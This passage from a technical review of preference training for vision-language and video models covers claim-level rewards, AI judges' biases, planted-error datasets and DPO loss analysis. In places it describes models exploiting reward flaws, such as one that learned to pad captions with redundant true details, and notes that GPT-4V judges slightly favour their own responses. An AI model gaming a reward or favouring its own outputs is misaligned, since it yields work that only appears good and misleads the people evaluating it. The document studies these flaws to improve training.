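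How the wrong answers were produced made a larger difference. On VideoChat2, another 7-billion-parameter model, RRPO with wrong answers generated from the unaltered video lowered the average by 3.5 points. Shuffling the frames alone left the average unchanged, masking them alone raised it by 2.0, and doing both raised it by 4.1. So shuffling produced useful errors only when the frames were also masked.

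### Rewards for citing the right moment

Several methods from 2026 require the model to cite its evidence and reward it for citing the right part of the video. *Reasoning as Intersection* (2026) explains that rewards designed for text or images may not be enough for video, because they check a model's logic or its reading of an image, while a video model must also find evidence scattered among many repetitive frames.

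In *TimeThink* (2026), a reasoning step can cite an interval $p_k$, and its reward is the best overlap with any of the true evidence segments $E$:

$$R_k = \max_{g \in E} \frac{|p_k \cap g|}{|p_k \cup g|}$$

If the cat is visible for three seconds and the model cites a six-second interval containing them, the reward is 0.5. Citing the whole three minutes gives less than 0.02, so the model gains little from vague citations. But the reward doesn't depend on the step's description of the video, so a model could cite exactly the right seconds, call the cat a dog, and still get the full reward of 1.

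*SER* (2026) checks more of the content. Each evidence claim contains an object, a box and a timestamp, and its score combines a referee's judgement of the visual evidence with a penalty for errors in timing. *SER* then averages these scores into one reward for the response. *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) instead shuffles the frames around an event's start and end and rewards reasoning that becomes much less probable as a result, because reasoning that stays just as probable evidently didn't depend on the order of the frames.

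ProcessThinker also averages its step scores. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (November 2026) tests step-level credit more directly, in small video models. One of its rewards measures how well each cited box matches the reference, and another measures how much the right answer's probability falls when a step is removed. The experiments either combine these rewards into one for the whole response or apply them to the tokens of each step.

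Applying the process rewards at full weight to each step made training unstable and produced the lowest accuracy of any version (84.2%) and the worst match with the reference evidence. At a weight of 0.3, training was stable and accuracy equalled that of the response-level version. Adding the process rewards improved the evidence score by 0.017, but rerunning the baseline with a different random seed changed it by 0.015. Most of the earlier video ablations give one score per setting, so differences of about a point deserve similar caution.

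#### Checking captions claim by claim

For long captions, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, combine claim-level checks with a response-level reward, much as *RLAIF-V* does for images. A large vision-language model splits a caption into claims, checks each against the video, and matches the supported ones with claims from a reference caption by Gemini. Within a category of claims, let $C$ be the number of claims, $S$ the number supported, $M$ the number also in the reference, and $C^*$ the number in the reference. Then:

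$$p = \frac{M + 0.5(S-M)}{C}, \qquad r = \frac{M + 0.5b}{C^* + 0.5b}, \qquad b = \min(S-M,\ C^*-M)$$

The reward is $0.7p + 0.3r$, averaged over categories, with a penalty for excess length. Suppose a caption of the kitchen clip makes five claims in one category. Three match the four reference claims, one is true but missing from the reference, and one has the kettle and the bread in the wrong order. Then $p$ is 0.70, $r$ is 0.78 and the reward is 0.72. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole caption, including the claim with the wrong order. Without the limit $b$, the model learned to add many true but redundant details.

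Gao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters and raised its precision on DREAM-1K, a video captioning test, from 33.4% to 48.2%, while recall fell from 38.3% to 36.3%. On another test, coverage rose from 71.5% to 78.6%. They used supervised training on 78,000 captions before GRPO, so these changes reflect the combined effect of both.

*VCap* (2026) divides the video instead of the caption. It scores the full caption against the whole video and also scores a caption of one randomly chosen segment, because a global score can give brief events too little weight. The three seconds with the cat would count for much more in a ten-second segment than in the full clip. The global score is still needed to check the order of the kettle and the bread if no single segment contains both.

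### What carries over from images

Of the findings on images, the importance of well-made pairs carries over most clearly to video. Ordinary DPO gave very different results on LLaVA-Hound's and VistaDPO's data, and TPO did better than training on caption-scored pairs made from the same videos. The weighted loss from *RLHF-V* also did slightly better than DPO, much as it had on images.

*RLAIF-V* found that both answers should come from the model in training, but this has been tested less directly. Using mistakes on unaltered videos did harm in RRPO, but that doesn't contradict the finding, because only the rejected answer came from the model and the preferred one came from a dataset. VideoPASTA takes both answers from the target model. It also worked with answers from a different model, though the gains were mostly smaller.

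Claim-by-claim checking may be harder for video than for images. To check whether the woman filled the kettle before slicing the bread, a labeller has to find both events and compare their times. Neither the video results nor the earlier image results measure how much less reliable labellers are on such claims.

These video experiments also don't test human correction of the wrong words, as in *RLHF-V*. VistaDPO's annotators marked times and objects in the video, and GPT-4o-mini produced RRPO's word-level marks. A clean comparison would train on the same pairs four times, with the loss using the locations of the wrong words, the relevant seconds, both, or neither.

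## How AI-generated labels are produced and checked

Finer feedback helps only if the labeller can give it reliably, and in the video experiments the labeller was usually another model. Suppose a model checks the kitchen description claim by claim, approves 95% of true claims and catches 80% of false ones. With one false claim in six, it gives the right verdict 92.5% of the time. But true claims are much more common than false ones, so about a quarter of the claims it rejects are true:

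$$\frac{\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.05}{\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.80} \approx 0.24$$

A loss that penalises the rejected words would penalise about one correct clause for every three invented ones. Using the same verdicts only to choose between two responses, as *RLAIF-V* does, reduces the effect of these errors, because mistakes about claims that both responses make cancel out.

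Wrong labels on pairs also harm training. At the start of DPO training, a reversed label flips the sign of that pair's gradient. If a share $a$ of the labels is right and the mistakes are random, the average signal shrinks to $2a - 1$ of its full size, which is 80% when $a$ is 90% and 34% when $a$ is 67%. More data can make up for this weaker signal, but it can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

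### Scores, pairs and rankings from the same judges

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the form of the question matters. Vision-language models judged responses from six models on 14 datasets in three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses with ties allowed, and a ranking without ties. Six of the paper's authors supplied the human judgements.

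| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Agreement on pairs, with ties | Agreement on pairs, without ties | Distance from human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 0.184 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 0.501 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.225 | 38.4% | 50.4% | 0.597 |

The last column shows the number of edits needed to turn one order into the other, divided by the length of the list. Identical orders score 0, and a random order of four responses would average about 0.66.

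GPT-4V's judgments were most reliable and most repeatable when it compared pairs of responses. When Chen and colleagues asked it the same question six times, it gave the same answer more than half the time for 68% of pairs, 61% of scores and 42% of rankings. Of the weaker judges, Gemini gave nearly everything a score of about 4, and LLaVA, when the prompt contained a sequence like "ABCD", returned that sequence as its ranking 88% of the time.

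AI judges' biases carry over into the training data they label. In a test of length bias, GPT-4 lengthened answers without changing their meaning. The scores GPT-4V gave rose by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and Gemini's rose by 0.75. GPT-4V also slightly favoured its own responses, which is a concern for the VLFeedback data, where it rated its own responses alongside those of other models.

A three-step procedure that asked the judges for more reasoning reduced hallucinations in their written analyses, but GPT-4V's agreement with people on untied pairs fell from 80.6% to 72.8% on the ten datasets used for this test.

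On a sample of about a tenth of the data, GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8% of untied pairs without seeing any image, and on 87.8% when it had a written description instead. People evidently preferred many of these responses for reasons visible in the text, such as completeness or clear explanation. High agreement with human preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge has checked for hallucinations.

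### Mistakes that only the picture reveals

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested that ability directly in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They changed one visual detail in correct responses, such as a colour, count or position, but kept the reasoning plausible. In a second version, they damaged the reasoning as well. Judges picked the correct response over the version with both errors more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over ten points when only the visual detail was wrong.

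The team counted an error whenever the altered response scored at least as high as the correct one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B erred on 30.5% of the comparisons, and Flex-Judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, on 23.5%. The team then asked each judge directly about the altered detail. In more than half of its errors, the judge answered correctly. For example, it answered that there were two cups, although it had given a high score to the response that said there were four.

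This is good evidence for checking claims one at a time, since the judge needs the direct question to use the visual information. Training can also narrow the gap. Flex-Judge's error rate fell to 14.3% after GRPO on about 3,000 sets of correct and damaged responses.

Progress on the older benchmark is harder to read. Here are the newer judges next to the OpenAI models, as Park and colleagues list them:

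| Judge | Agreement on pairs, without ties | Distance from human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 71.7% | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | not listed |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| The same after training on visual errors | 69.1% | 0.444 |

GPT-4V's 71.7% comes from another team's run of the same benchmark on which Chen and colleagues measured 77.3%, and that gap is larger than the gain from training. The paper also describes its trained judges as comparable to GPT-4o at giving scores, with an average correlation of 0.457 for the Qwen3 version and 0.439 for GPT-4o. But the 14 results printed for the trained judge average 0.38, while GPT-4o's average 0.439 as reported, so 0.457 and 0.439 probably don't measure the same thing. The trained judges are also very small, so their results are weak evidence of what the largest models of late 2026 can do.

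A single preference label doesn't show why a judge was right. *Multi-Crit* (2026) therefore has human labels for each criterion, where earlier benchmarks had one overall label per pair. It also uses longer responses, averaging 164 words. Labels for each criterion can distinguish a judge that prefers a response because the other one invents a cat from a judge that prefers it for its layout. The check on LLaVA-Hound's video labels involved no human judgements.

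### Adding up verdicts on claims

A labeller that checks claims still needs a rule for turning the verdicts into a preference, and the rule brings a bias of its own. Suppose a response makes $n$ claims, of which $e$ are false. The labeller wrongly rejects a true claim with probability $f$ and misses a false one with probability $m$. The expected number of rejected claims is

$$n f + e\,(1 - m - f)$$

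and the expected share of approved claims is

$$(1 - f) - \frac{e}{n}\,(1 - m - f)$$

*RLAIF-V* ranks responses by the number of rejected claims, so each extra true claim adds $f$ rejections on average. With the rates from the start of this section, 16 extra true claims add as many expected rejections as one false claim, so training on an unreliable labeller's rankings pushes the model to say less. Ranking by the share of claims rejected removes this problem, because $f$ lowers every response's expected score by the same amount, but a response can then improve its score by adding true claims while keeping its false ones.

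*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a labelling method called FeedQuill. As in *RLAIF-V*, a language model splits each response into small statements to check against the image, but FeedQuill combines the verdicts of several open vision-language models. It labels the response with the larger share of correct statements as preferred. That share doesn't reflect how many statements a response makes, which FeedQuill tries to correct for with a second set of pairs, where the response with more statements is labelled as preferred whether or not they are true. The team trains one reward model on each set, adds their outputs with half weight on the second, and uses the total as the reward for PPO on image captions.

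Neither reward was much use alone. These are the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B on LLaVA-Bench and on DeCapBench, the team's own test of detailed captions:

| Reward | LLaVA-Bench | DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 65.3 | 24.5 |
| Share of correct statements | 67.3 | 25.2 |
| Number of statements | 46.2 | 10.0 |
| Both | 76.0 | 34.5 |

Rewarding quantity alone badly damaged the model, as one would expect, because that reward counts false statements the same as true ones. Adding it to the accuracy reward, however, produced most of the gain.

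DeCapBench also splits captions into statements and has GPT-4o check them, so the training reward and the test have a lot in common. Ye and colleagues did compare the benchmark's score with human ratings of 500 captions and found a correlation of 0.66, against 0.35 for scoring in the style of *RLAIF-V*. But that score uses GPT-4o and detailed captions written by people. FeedQuill's labellers have neither, so the 0.66 isn't a measure of how accurate the training labels are. (The paper also prints the letter X where the number of annotators should be.)

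Results also depended on which model wrote the responses being judged. LLaVA 1.5 13B scored better on a hallucination test when trained on pairs of its own responses (2.74) than on pairs from other models (2.53). It wrote more detailed captions when trained on other models' responses, scoring 34.8 on DeCapBench against 26.3 with its own. Training on both gave the best results on every test.

### Planting the error instead of finding it

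Park and colleagues point out that models are better at writing a subtle visual error than at detecting one. Adding a mistake to a good answer therefore produces a pair in which the worse answer and the location of its error are known without anyone having to judge the two.

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called POVID, which takes 17,000 answers from LLaVA's own training data as the preferred responses and has GPT-4V insert errors into them to produce the rejected ones. GPT-4V added objects that often occur with those in the picture, changed attributes, or changed the relationships between objects. In one example, it added fishing poles to an answer about two men in a boat.

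A second stage induces mistakes in the model by adding noise to the image. The team records the model's most likely next word at each point in the correct answer. After "there are a knife and", for example, the model may predict "fork", because forks go with knives, even though the picture shows a plate. The predicted words form another rejected response, which changes as the model is trained.

For LLaVA 1.5 7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 66.8% to 39.6% with GPT-4V's errors alone, 50.4% with the noise alone and 31.8% with both. Ye and colleagues also list 31.8% after POVID but give 47.8% for the same starting model, a drop less than half as large.

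The method assumes that the original answers are right. If one contains a hallucination, DPO makes the model more likely to produce it. The planted errors also reflect GPT-4V's choice of mistakes and its phrasing.

#### What a reward model learns from each dataset

A transfer test by Ye and colleagues suggests that this phrasing matters. They trained a reward model on each of several preference datasets and tested every model on held-out pairs from all of them. The last column shows each model's average accuracy on the five other datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

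| Training pairs | Source of the rejected response | Own held-out pairs | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Errors planted by GPT-4V | 99.5% | 46.9% |
| STIC | Altered images and prompts | 99.9% | 45.6% |
| RLHF-V | The original, before people corrected it | 94.7% | 54.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Sampled, with claims checked | 68.1% | 63.8% |

A reward model that is nearly perfect on POVID's pairs but right only 30.6% of the time on RLHF-V's has learned some feature that marks rejected answers in POVID and preferred answers in RLHF-V, rather than how to recognise hallucinations. Of the four datasets, RLAIF-V produces the lowest accuracy on its own test pairs, but what a model learns from it transfers best to other datasets. Training on FeedQuill's pairs transferred better still, with an average accuracy across all six outside datasets of 71.3% using 10,000 pairs and 75.2% using the full set.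 None of these datasets has perfect labels, so the figures measure how well their labels agree with each other.

#### Matching the wrong answer in length and style

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, also plant errors but try to remove the cues that reveal them. GPT-4o edits a correct answer without seeing the image, following task-specific instructions. For a counting question it changes only the count, so "two cups sit by the sink" might become "four cups sit by the sink". The prompt lists replacements that GPT-4o has used too often, so that it doesn't, for example, change every colour to red. The team made 30,000 pairs of correct and edited answers this way.

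They measured how much the two answers in each pair differ. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much longer the rejected answer is on average, counting pairs where it is shorter as negative.

| Dataset | Word edits between the answers | Typical difference in length (tokens) | Rejected minus preferred (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | about −1 |
| POVID | 30 | 16 | about +3 |
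| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | about 0 |

VaPR's pairs are clearly the closest in length. The answers in *RLAIF-V*'s pairs differ by 15 tokens, but the preferred answer is longer about as often as it is shorter, so length doesn't predict the label. In POVID the rejected answer is longer in 76% of pairs, so a model can do quite well by preferring the shorter one.

The training curves fit this account. On POVID's data, the model soon ranked every training pair correctly, while on VaPR's data it improved slowly. Large style differences would produce that pattern, but so would planted errors that are easy to spot.

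VaPR raised LLaVA 1.5's average over ten benchmarks by 6% to 7% and Qwen2.5-VL's by 1% to 2%, though it slightly lowered LLaVA 1.5 7B's POPE score, from 85.9 to 85.4. Qwen3-32B, an open model, worked almost as well as GPT-4o as the editor. In a human audit of 500 pairs, 97% met the team's criteria for a good wrong answer, which makes this one of the better-checked synthetic datasets. The audit can't show whether the errors resemble those the model makes by itself. An editor that doesn't see the image won't know, for example, that the model tends to report a cat in the dim corner of a kitchen.

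### How well models find the wrong words

Planted errors also produce span labels without separate annotation. *HalLoc* (2025) contains 155,000 samples with token-level labels, made by inserting false answers into correct text. *HalluScope* (2026) starts from a model's response, adding errors if it matches the known answer and annotating the existing errors if it doesn't.

Finding errors that nobody planted is much harder. Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024), in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, trained LLaVA models to label each token in M-HalDetect's descriptions without being given segment boundaries. A predicted span counted as correct if it had the right label and the words it shared with the annotator's span made up at least half of all the words the two spans covered. The best F1 was about 33%. When the detector was given the annotators'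 boundaries and only had to classify each segment as accurate or not, F1 was 81.6%, not far below the roughly 86% agreement estimated for human annotators.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding where an error starts and stops, which is partly a matter of convention. If the annotator marked "a cat sleeps in the corner" and the detector marks "a cat", they share two words out of six and the detector gets no credit, though its mark might be more useful for training. A 33% F1 therefore understates how well the detector finds errors, but a loss that relies on the exact boundaries would still often act on the wrong words.

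Synthetic errors help when human labels are scarce. Whitehead and colleagues used a text-only model to replace phrases tied to objects in an image with plausible alternatives, and trained on 121,000 of these examples before using human-labelled data. This raised F1 from 18.0% to 25.3% with 500 human-labelled descriptions, but made little difference with 10,000.

*SpanCalib-VLM* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in newer detectors. Models that write out the faulty spans overlap well with human marks, but they are overconfident and can take 23 seconds per sample. Models that label tokens directly are fast and give better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the spans they rate 80% likely to be wrong are wrong, but they draw span boundaries too conservatively. The paper takes candidate spans from the first kind of model and probabilities from the second. Calibrated probabilities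 would let a training loss give doubtful marks less weight.

### Rechecking HSA-DPO's pairs

Few teams recheck the labels in a released dataset. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (*Beyond Seeing*, November 2026) did so for the 8,386 pairs released for HSA-DPO, in which the preferred response is a model's rewrite of a faulty one.

Two inexpensive judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, received the image and both responses and assessed whether the rewrite was a clear improvement. The team kept a pair if either judge approved the rewrite. If both rejected it, LLaVA 1.5 7B rewrote the preferred response again and GPT-4.1 mini checked the result. The team ran the process twice, and the second time the judging prompt included two worked examples, one approval and one rejection.

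| | Without examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | 7,818 | 7,132 |
| Rejected by both judges | 568 (6.8%) | 1,254 (15.0%) |
| Rewritten again | 473 | 1,063 |
| Rewrite approved | 244 | 746 |
| Pairs used for training | 8,062 | 7,874 |

Adding two short text-only examples more than doubled the number of rejections, so neither 6.8% nor 15.0% is a reliable estimate of how many pairs are bad. The design also favours approval. If each judge independently let half of the bad pairs through, together they would catch only a quarter. The prompt also identified the rewrite and listed the errors it was supposed to have fixed, which could bias the judges towards approving it.

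The team then trained LLaVA 1.5 7B in four ways. Plain DPO and HSA-DPO, which weights the rejected response by the severity of its errors, used all the released pairs. The two checked sets used a different loss, which asks for a wider gap between the responses when the errors are severe:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \lambda \bar S\,]\big)$$

$\bar S$ is the average severity of the rejected response's errors, scaled from 0 to 1, and the constants are $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Lower scores in the table are better, except for Cover and POPE.

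| Measure | Before training | DPO | HSA-DPO | Checked, no examples | Checked, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: responses with an invented object | 53.00 | 37.67 | 38.00 | 36.00 | 40.33 |
| Object HalBench: invented share of mentions | 15.72 | 11.98 | 11.74 | 10.41 | 12.81 |
| AMBER: invented share of mentions | 7.70 | 5.20 | 5.50 | 5.30 | 5.60 |
| AMBER: any hallucination | 35.90 | 25.20 | 25.10 | 25.50 | 26.90 |
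| AMBER: Cog | 4.30 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.70 |
| AMBER: Cover | 51.70 | 49.90 | 50.00 | 49.60 | 50.40 |
| POPE: F1 | 84.18 | 83.88 | 83.91 | 83.87 | not available |

Training on these pairs clearly reduced hallucination in descriptions, but most of the other differences in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. The Object HalBench figures are consistent with a test of 300 responses. If so, the checked set without examples beat plain DPO by five responses. Weighting by severity made no visible difference, with HSA-DPO slightly worse than DPO on some measures and slightly better on others.

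This is expected for the new loss, since at the start of training the most severe errors get a gradient only 2.5% larger than under plain DPO. The checking can't have changed much either, since it left 93% of the pairs unchanged. Checking with two examples altered or removed more pairs, and the resulting model hallucinated the most of the four. This may be because LLaVA 1.5 7B, which hallucinates a lot, wrote the 746 replacements, but the difference could also be chance.

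Coverage fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points in every version. The team ran POPE using absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, and training made the model answer "yes" less often. For the three versions with complete results, precision rose from 89.9% to between 90.3% and 90.7%, recall fell from 79.1% to about 78%, and F1 fell slightly.

Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They tested one model, with one run per setting and no confidence intervals. Checking, repair, the loss and the number of pairs all changed together, so their separate effects can't be determined from the results. They no longer have some of the individual outputs, and they warn against comparing their scores with published ones. HSA-DPO's original results were far better, with 5.3% on Object HalBench. Most importantly, nobody checked a sample of the pairs to see whether the judges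 were right.

### What a sound check would need

A human audit should sample accepted pairs as well as rejected ones, because mistakes in the accepted pairs end up in the training data. Annotators should see the two responses in random order, without being told which is supposed to be better. If accuracy is 90%, a sample of 500 pairs estimates it to within about 2.6 percentage points, compared with nearly 11 for a sample of 30.

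Raw agreement then needs a correction for chance. The usual one is Cohen's kappa, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random, in their usual proportions:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The judges in *Beyond Seeing* initially accepted 93% of pairs. If a person also approved 93% of them, but independently of the judges, the two would still agree 87% of the time, and kappa would be 0. Ties need to be reported separately because the way they are counted can also inflate agreement. Leaving them out raised GPT-4V's agreement with people by 14 points in tests by Chen and colleagues, and counting them as agreement, as *RLAIF-V* did, would raise it further.

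The judge should also be independent of the models involved. If GPT-4V writes some of the responses, it shouldn't be the only model rating them, and the model that labelled the training data shouldn't grade the final test. Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to if the two share training data or weaknesses. In *Beyond Seeing*, one OpenAI model rejected pairs and another checked the repaired versions.

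Length bias is easy to test by padding a response without adding information and seeing whether its score rises, or by cutting true details and seeing whether its score falls. Another test is to measure how often the rule "prefer the shorter response" reproduces the labels. A judge given only the text provides a further baseline. If it agrees with people about as often as the judge given the image does, the labels may be useful for teaching style, but they aren't evidence that the judge checked the responses against the image.

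## Does localised credit help, or do better pairs do the work?

Training may not need labels that mark which words were wrong, even if those labels are all correct. DPO compares two responses, and if they differ in a single phrase, the comparison already locates the error. People who favour span-level losses answer that it does so only roughly, so extra weight on the wrong words should still help. The DPO formula resolves part of this disagreement, and several experiments on stored preference data provide evidence on the rest.

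### What cancels in a pair

The DPO loss depends on a pair only through the difference $d(y_w) - d(y_l)$. Write $d_t(y)$ for the part that token $t$ contributes:

$$d_t(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the two responses first differ at position $s$. Before $s$ they have the same tokens after the same words, so each $d_t$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

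$$d(y_w) - d(y_l) = \sum_{t \ge s} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge s} d_t(y_l)$$

The terms for the shared opening cancel in the loss, and so in its gradient, at every stage of training. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *TAB-PO* for text-only models that extract structured records, and they point out that the cancellation stops where the two responses first differ. The terms for later words don't cancel, even when the words are identical in both responses, because they follow different text.

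A short example shows how much this matters. Let the preferred response be "There is a cup by the sink" and the rejected one "There is a cat by the sink". At each position the model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Making a word with probability $p$ more likely pushes its score up in proportion to $1-p$, and making it less likely pushes the score down by the same amount. With made-up probabilities, the pushes at the start of training are as follows, in units of $\beta/2$:

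| Word | Probability in preferred / rejected response | Push from preferred | Push from rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | 0.40 / 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| is | 0.90 / 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| a | 0.70 / 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| cup | 0.10 / 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| cat | 0.20 / 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| by | 0.50 / 0.20 | +0.50 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| the | 0.95 / 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
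| sink | 0.60 / 0.30 | +0.40 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

"Cup" and "cat" compete for the same position, so each response pushes on the scores of both words. The pushes add up to exactly +1 for "cup" and −1 for "cat", whatever the probabilities, and to zero for every other word the model might have written there. The later words "by the sink" are correct, but the model gives "by" and "sink" lower probabilities after "cat" than after "cup", so the downward pushes on them are larger than the upward ones. The pushes on "the" are equal but still don't cancel exactly, because the network computes the two scores from different preceding words.

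If the network treated the two endings alike, "cup" and "cat" would get 2.0 of the 2.6 units of push left after cancellation, or 77%. If it treated the endings as unrelated, nothing after the error would cancel, and the two words would get 2.0 of 4.5 units, or 44%. Both shares are far above 14%, the proportion of the pair's words that differ (2 of 14).

Real corrected responses are longer and contain several errors, with those in *RLHF-V* averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. If the segments fall at random, the first one starts a little over a quarter of the way in, so only the first 18 or so words, those before it, cancel exactly between the two responses. A span-level weight can therefore still affect training.

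Another way to deal with the later words is to leave them out. *SENTINEL*, the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), has the model continue an accurate description with different sentences, then pairs a sentence that invents an object with one that doesn't. Both sentences follow the same context and come from the model being trained, and little text follows the error. These pairs also make it easier to test new losses fairly. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) uses about 8,600 of the released pairs, unchanged, to train with its own loss, so any difference from earlier methods that used them can't be due to the pairs.

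Cancellation also has a drawback, because DPO gives no direct support to a correct word in the shared opening, even if the model is unsure of it. Fodeh and colleagues warn that correct words after the opening can also lose probability, as good answers sometimes did in AMP's training. For example, the loss improves if the log-probability of the correct word "cup" falls by 0.2 while that of the wrong word "cat" falls by 1.0. They therefore add a term that raises the probability of correct tokens the model is unsure of, which is separate from putting more weight on wrong ones. When they cut the term's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the average F1 fell by about one point on each of two datasets.

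### The same corrections with and without weights

*RLHF-V* provides the most direct test, comparing its weighted loss with plain DPO on the same corrected pairs. On MHumanEval, people found a hallucination in 55.5% of responses after training with the weighted loss and 57.5% after plain DPO, a difference of about three responses out of 146.

A gap of three responses can't be statistically significant here, whichever responses each model got right. In the most favourable case, the weighted model got three responses right that the other got wrong, and the two had the same result on every other response. If the models were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same model a quarter of the time.

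The results by type of error don't help the case much:

| Type of error | Responses with weights | Responses without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objects | 32 (21.9%) | 32 (21.9%) |
| Wrong positions | 11 (7.5%) | 17 (11.6%) |
| Wrong numbers | 21 (14.4%) | 17 (11.6%) |

The weighted loss did better on positions and worse on numbers. Only the six-response gap on positions could be statistically significant by conventional standards, and only if the weighted model fixed six responses without getting any others wrong. On MMHal-Bench, the two versions differed by two responses out of 96.

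Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they tested data efficiency. They replaced their own data with 2,200 human preferences about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF, in which people had only chosen the better response. A model trained on 200 corrected examples hallucinated about as often as one trained on all 2,200 preferences. They credit both clearer labels and more direct feedback on the wrong segments.

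But the datasets in this comparison differed in several ways. The prompts were different, and so were the models that wrote the responses. In a corrected pair, the preferred response is free of the errors the annotator found, while a response that was only ranked above another can still contain some. The two responses in a corrected pair are also nearly identical, while those in LLaVA-RLHF were written separately. Correcting 200 examples also takes more work than making 200 choices, because the examples contain about 530 corrected segments. The result is good evidence for collecting corrections, but it doesn't show that the loss needs to use their locations.

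### CHiP: four losses on one dataset

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, combined several levels of feedback in one training run. They used 5,000 pairs from the *RLHF-V* dataset to train Muffin and LLaVA-1.6 7B, with a loss in four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{segment}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$$

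The response part is ordinary DPO. The segment part is DPO with the weighted average from *RLHF-V*, except that a changed token has $1+\gamma$ times the weight of an unchanged one instead of $\gamma$ times. A program finds the hallucinated tokens by looking for stretches of more than two tokens that appear in the rejected response but not in the preferred one. No labeller marks them for this purpose, so the segment loss uses information already in the pair.

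The token part is the least localised, despite its name. It sums the divergence $D$ between the reference model's predictions and the trained model's, over every token of each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \text{sg}\big(\beta D(y_w)\big) - \beta D(y_l)$$

The operator sg stops the first term from affecting the gradient. As printed, minimising this loss moves the model away from the reference model at every token of the rejected response. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* uses the same expression but describes it as keeping the model close to the reference, which would need the opposite sign. With either sign, the term contains no information about which token is wrong.

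The image part keeps the preferred response fixed and makes it more likely with the real image than with a noisy copy.

Fu and colleagues removed these parts in turn from the LLaVA-1.6 version. Object HalBench has 300 test cases, so the percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of responses with an invented object:

| Losses used | Rate | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Response only (DPO) | 11.0% | 33 |
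| Response and image | 9.8% | 29 |
| Response, segment and token | 9.2% | 28 |
| Response, image and token | 8.6% | 26 |
| Response, image and segment | 6.1% | 18 |
| All four | 4.9% | 15 |

At these rates, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of four to five points, or somewhat less if both models tend to fail on the same images. The full method's 6.1-point lead over DPO is larger than that margin.

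Without the image loss, the segment and token losses together gained 1.8 points over DPO, which could easily be chance. With the image loss, they gained 4.8 points, just outside the margin. Most of that came from the segment loss, which lowered the rate by about 3.7 points with or without the token loss. The token loss lowered it by about 1.2 points, or three or four responses.

The image loss's contribution depends on when it is added. It lowered the rate by 1.3 points when added to plain DPO and by 4.3 when added last. The average is 2.8 points, a little under half of the total 6.1-point drop. On MMHal-Bench, the six versions differ by at most about four of the 96 questions, which is too few to tell them apart.

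These results are the best evidence for a segment loss on stored pairs, but they have two weaknesses. Fu and colleagues tuned the weight $\lambda$ on AMBER, one of the tests they also use to evaluate the final model. The segment loss also adds a second text comparison to the total loss, which changes the balance between text and image regardless of how individual words are weighted. Running the same extra term with all words weighted equally would have shown how much of the gain depended on singling out the changed words.

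The choice of image mattered as much as all the finer losses together. When Fu and colleagues replaced the noisy copy with a random image from the training set, the full method's rate rose from 4.9% to 10.9%, about the same as plain DPO. A cropped copy gave 5.8%, a rotated one 7.8% and a black rectangle 9.4%. The gap between the noisy and random images is well outside the margin of error and comes entirely from a better pair.

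#### On newer models

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* compares DPO, mDPO and CHiP on three models with the same 8,000 training examples. The figures are the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| DPO | 58.1 | 9.0 | 38.5 |
| mDPO | 35.7 | 8.7 | 39.2 |
| CHiP | 25.3 | 5.4 | 37.2 |

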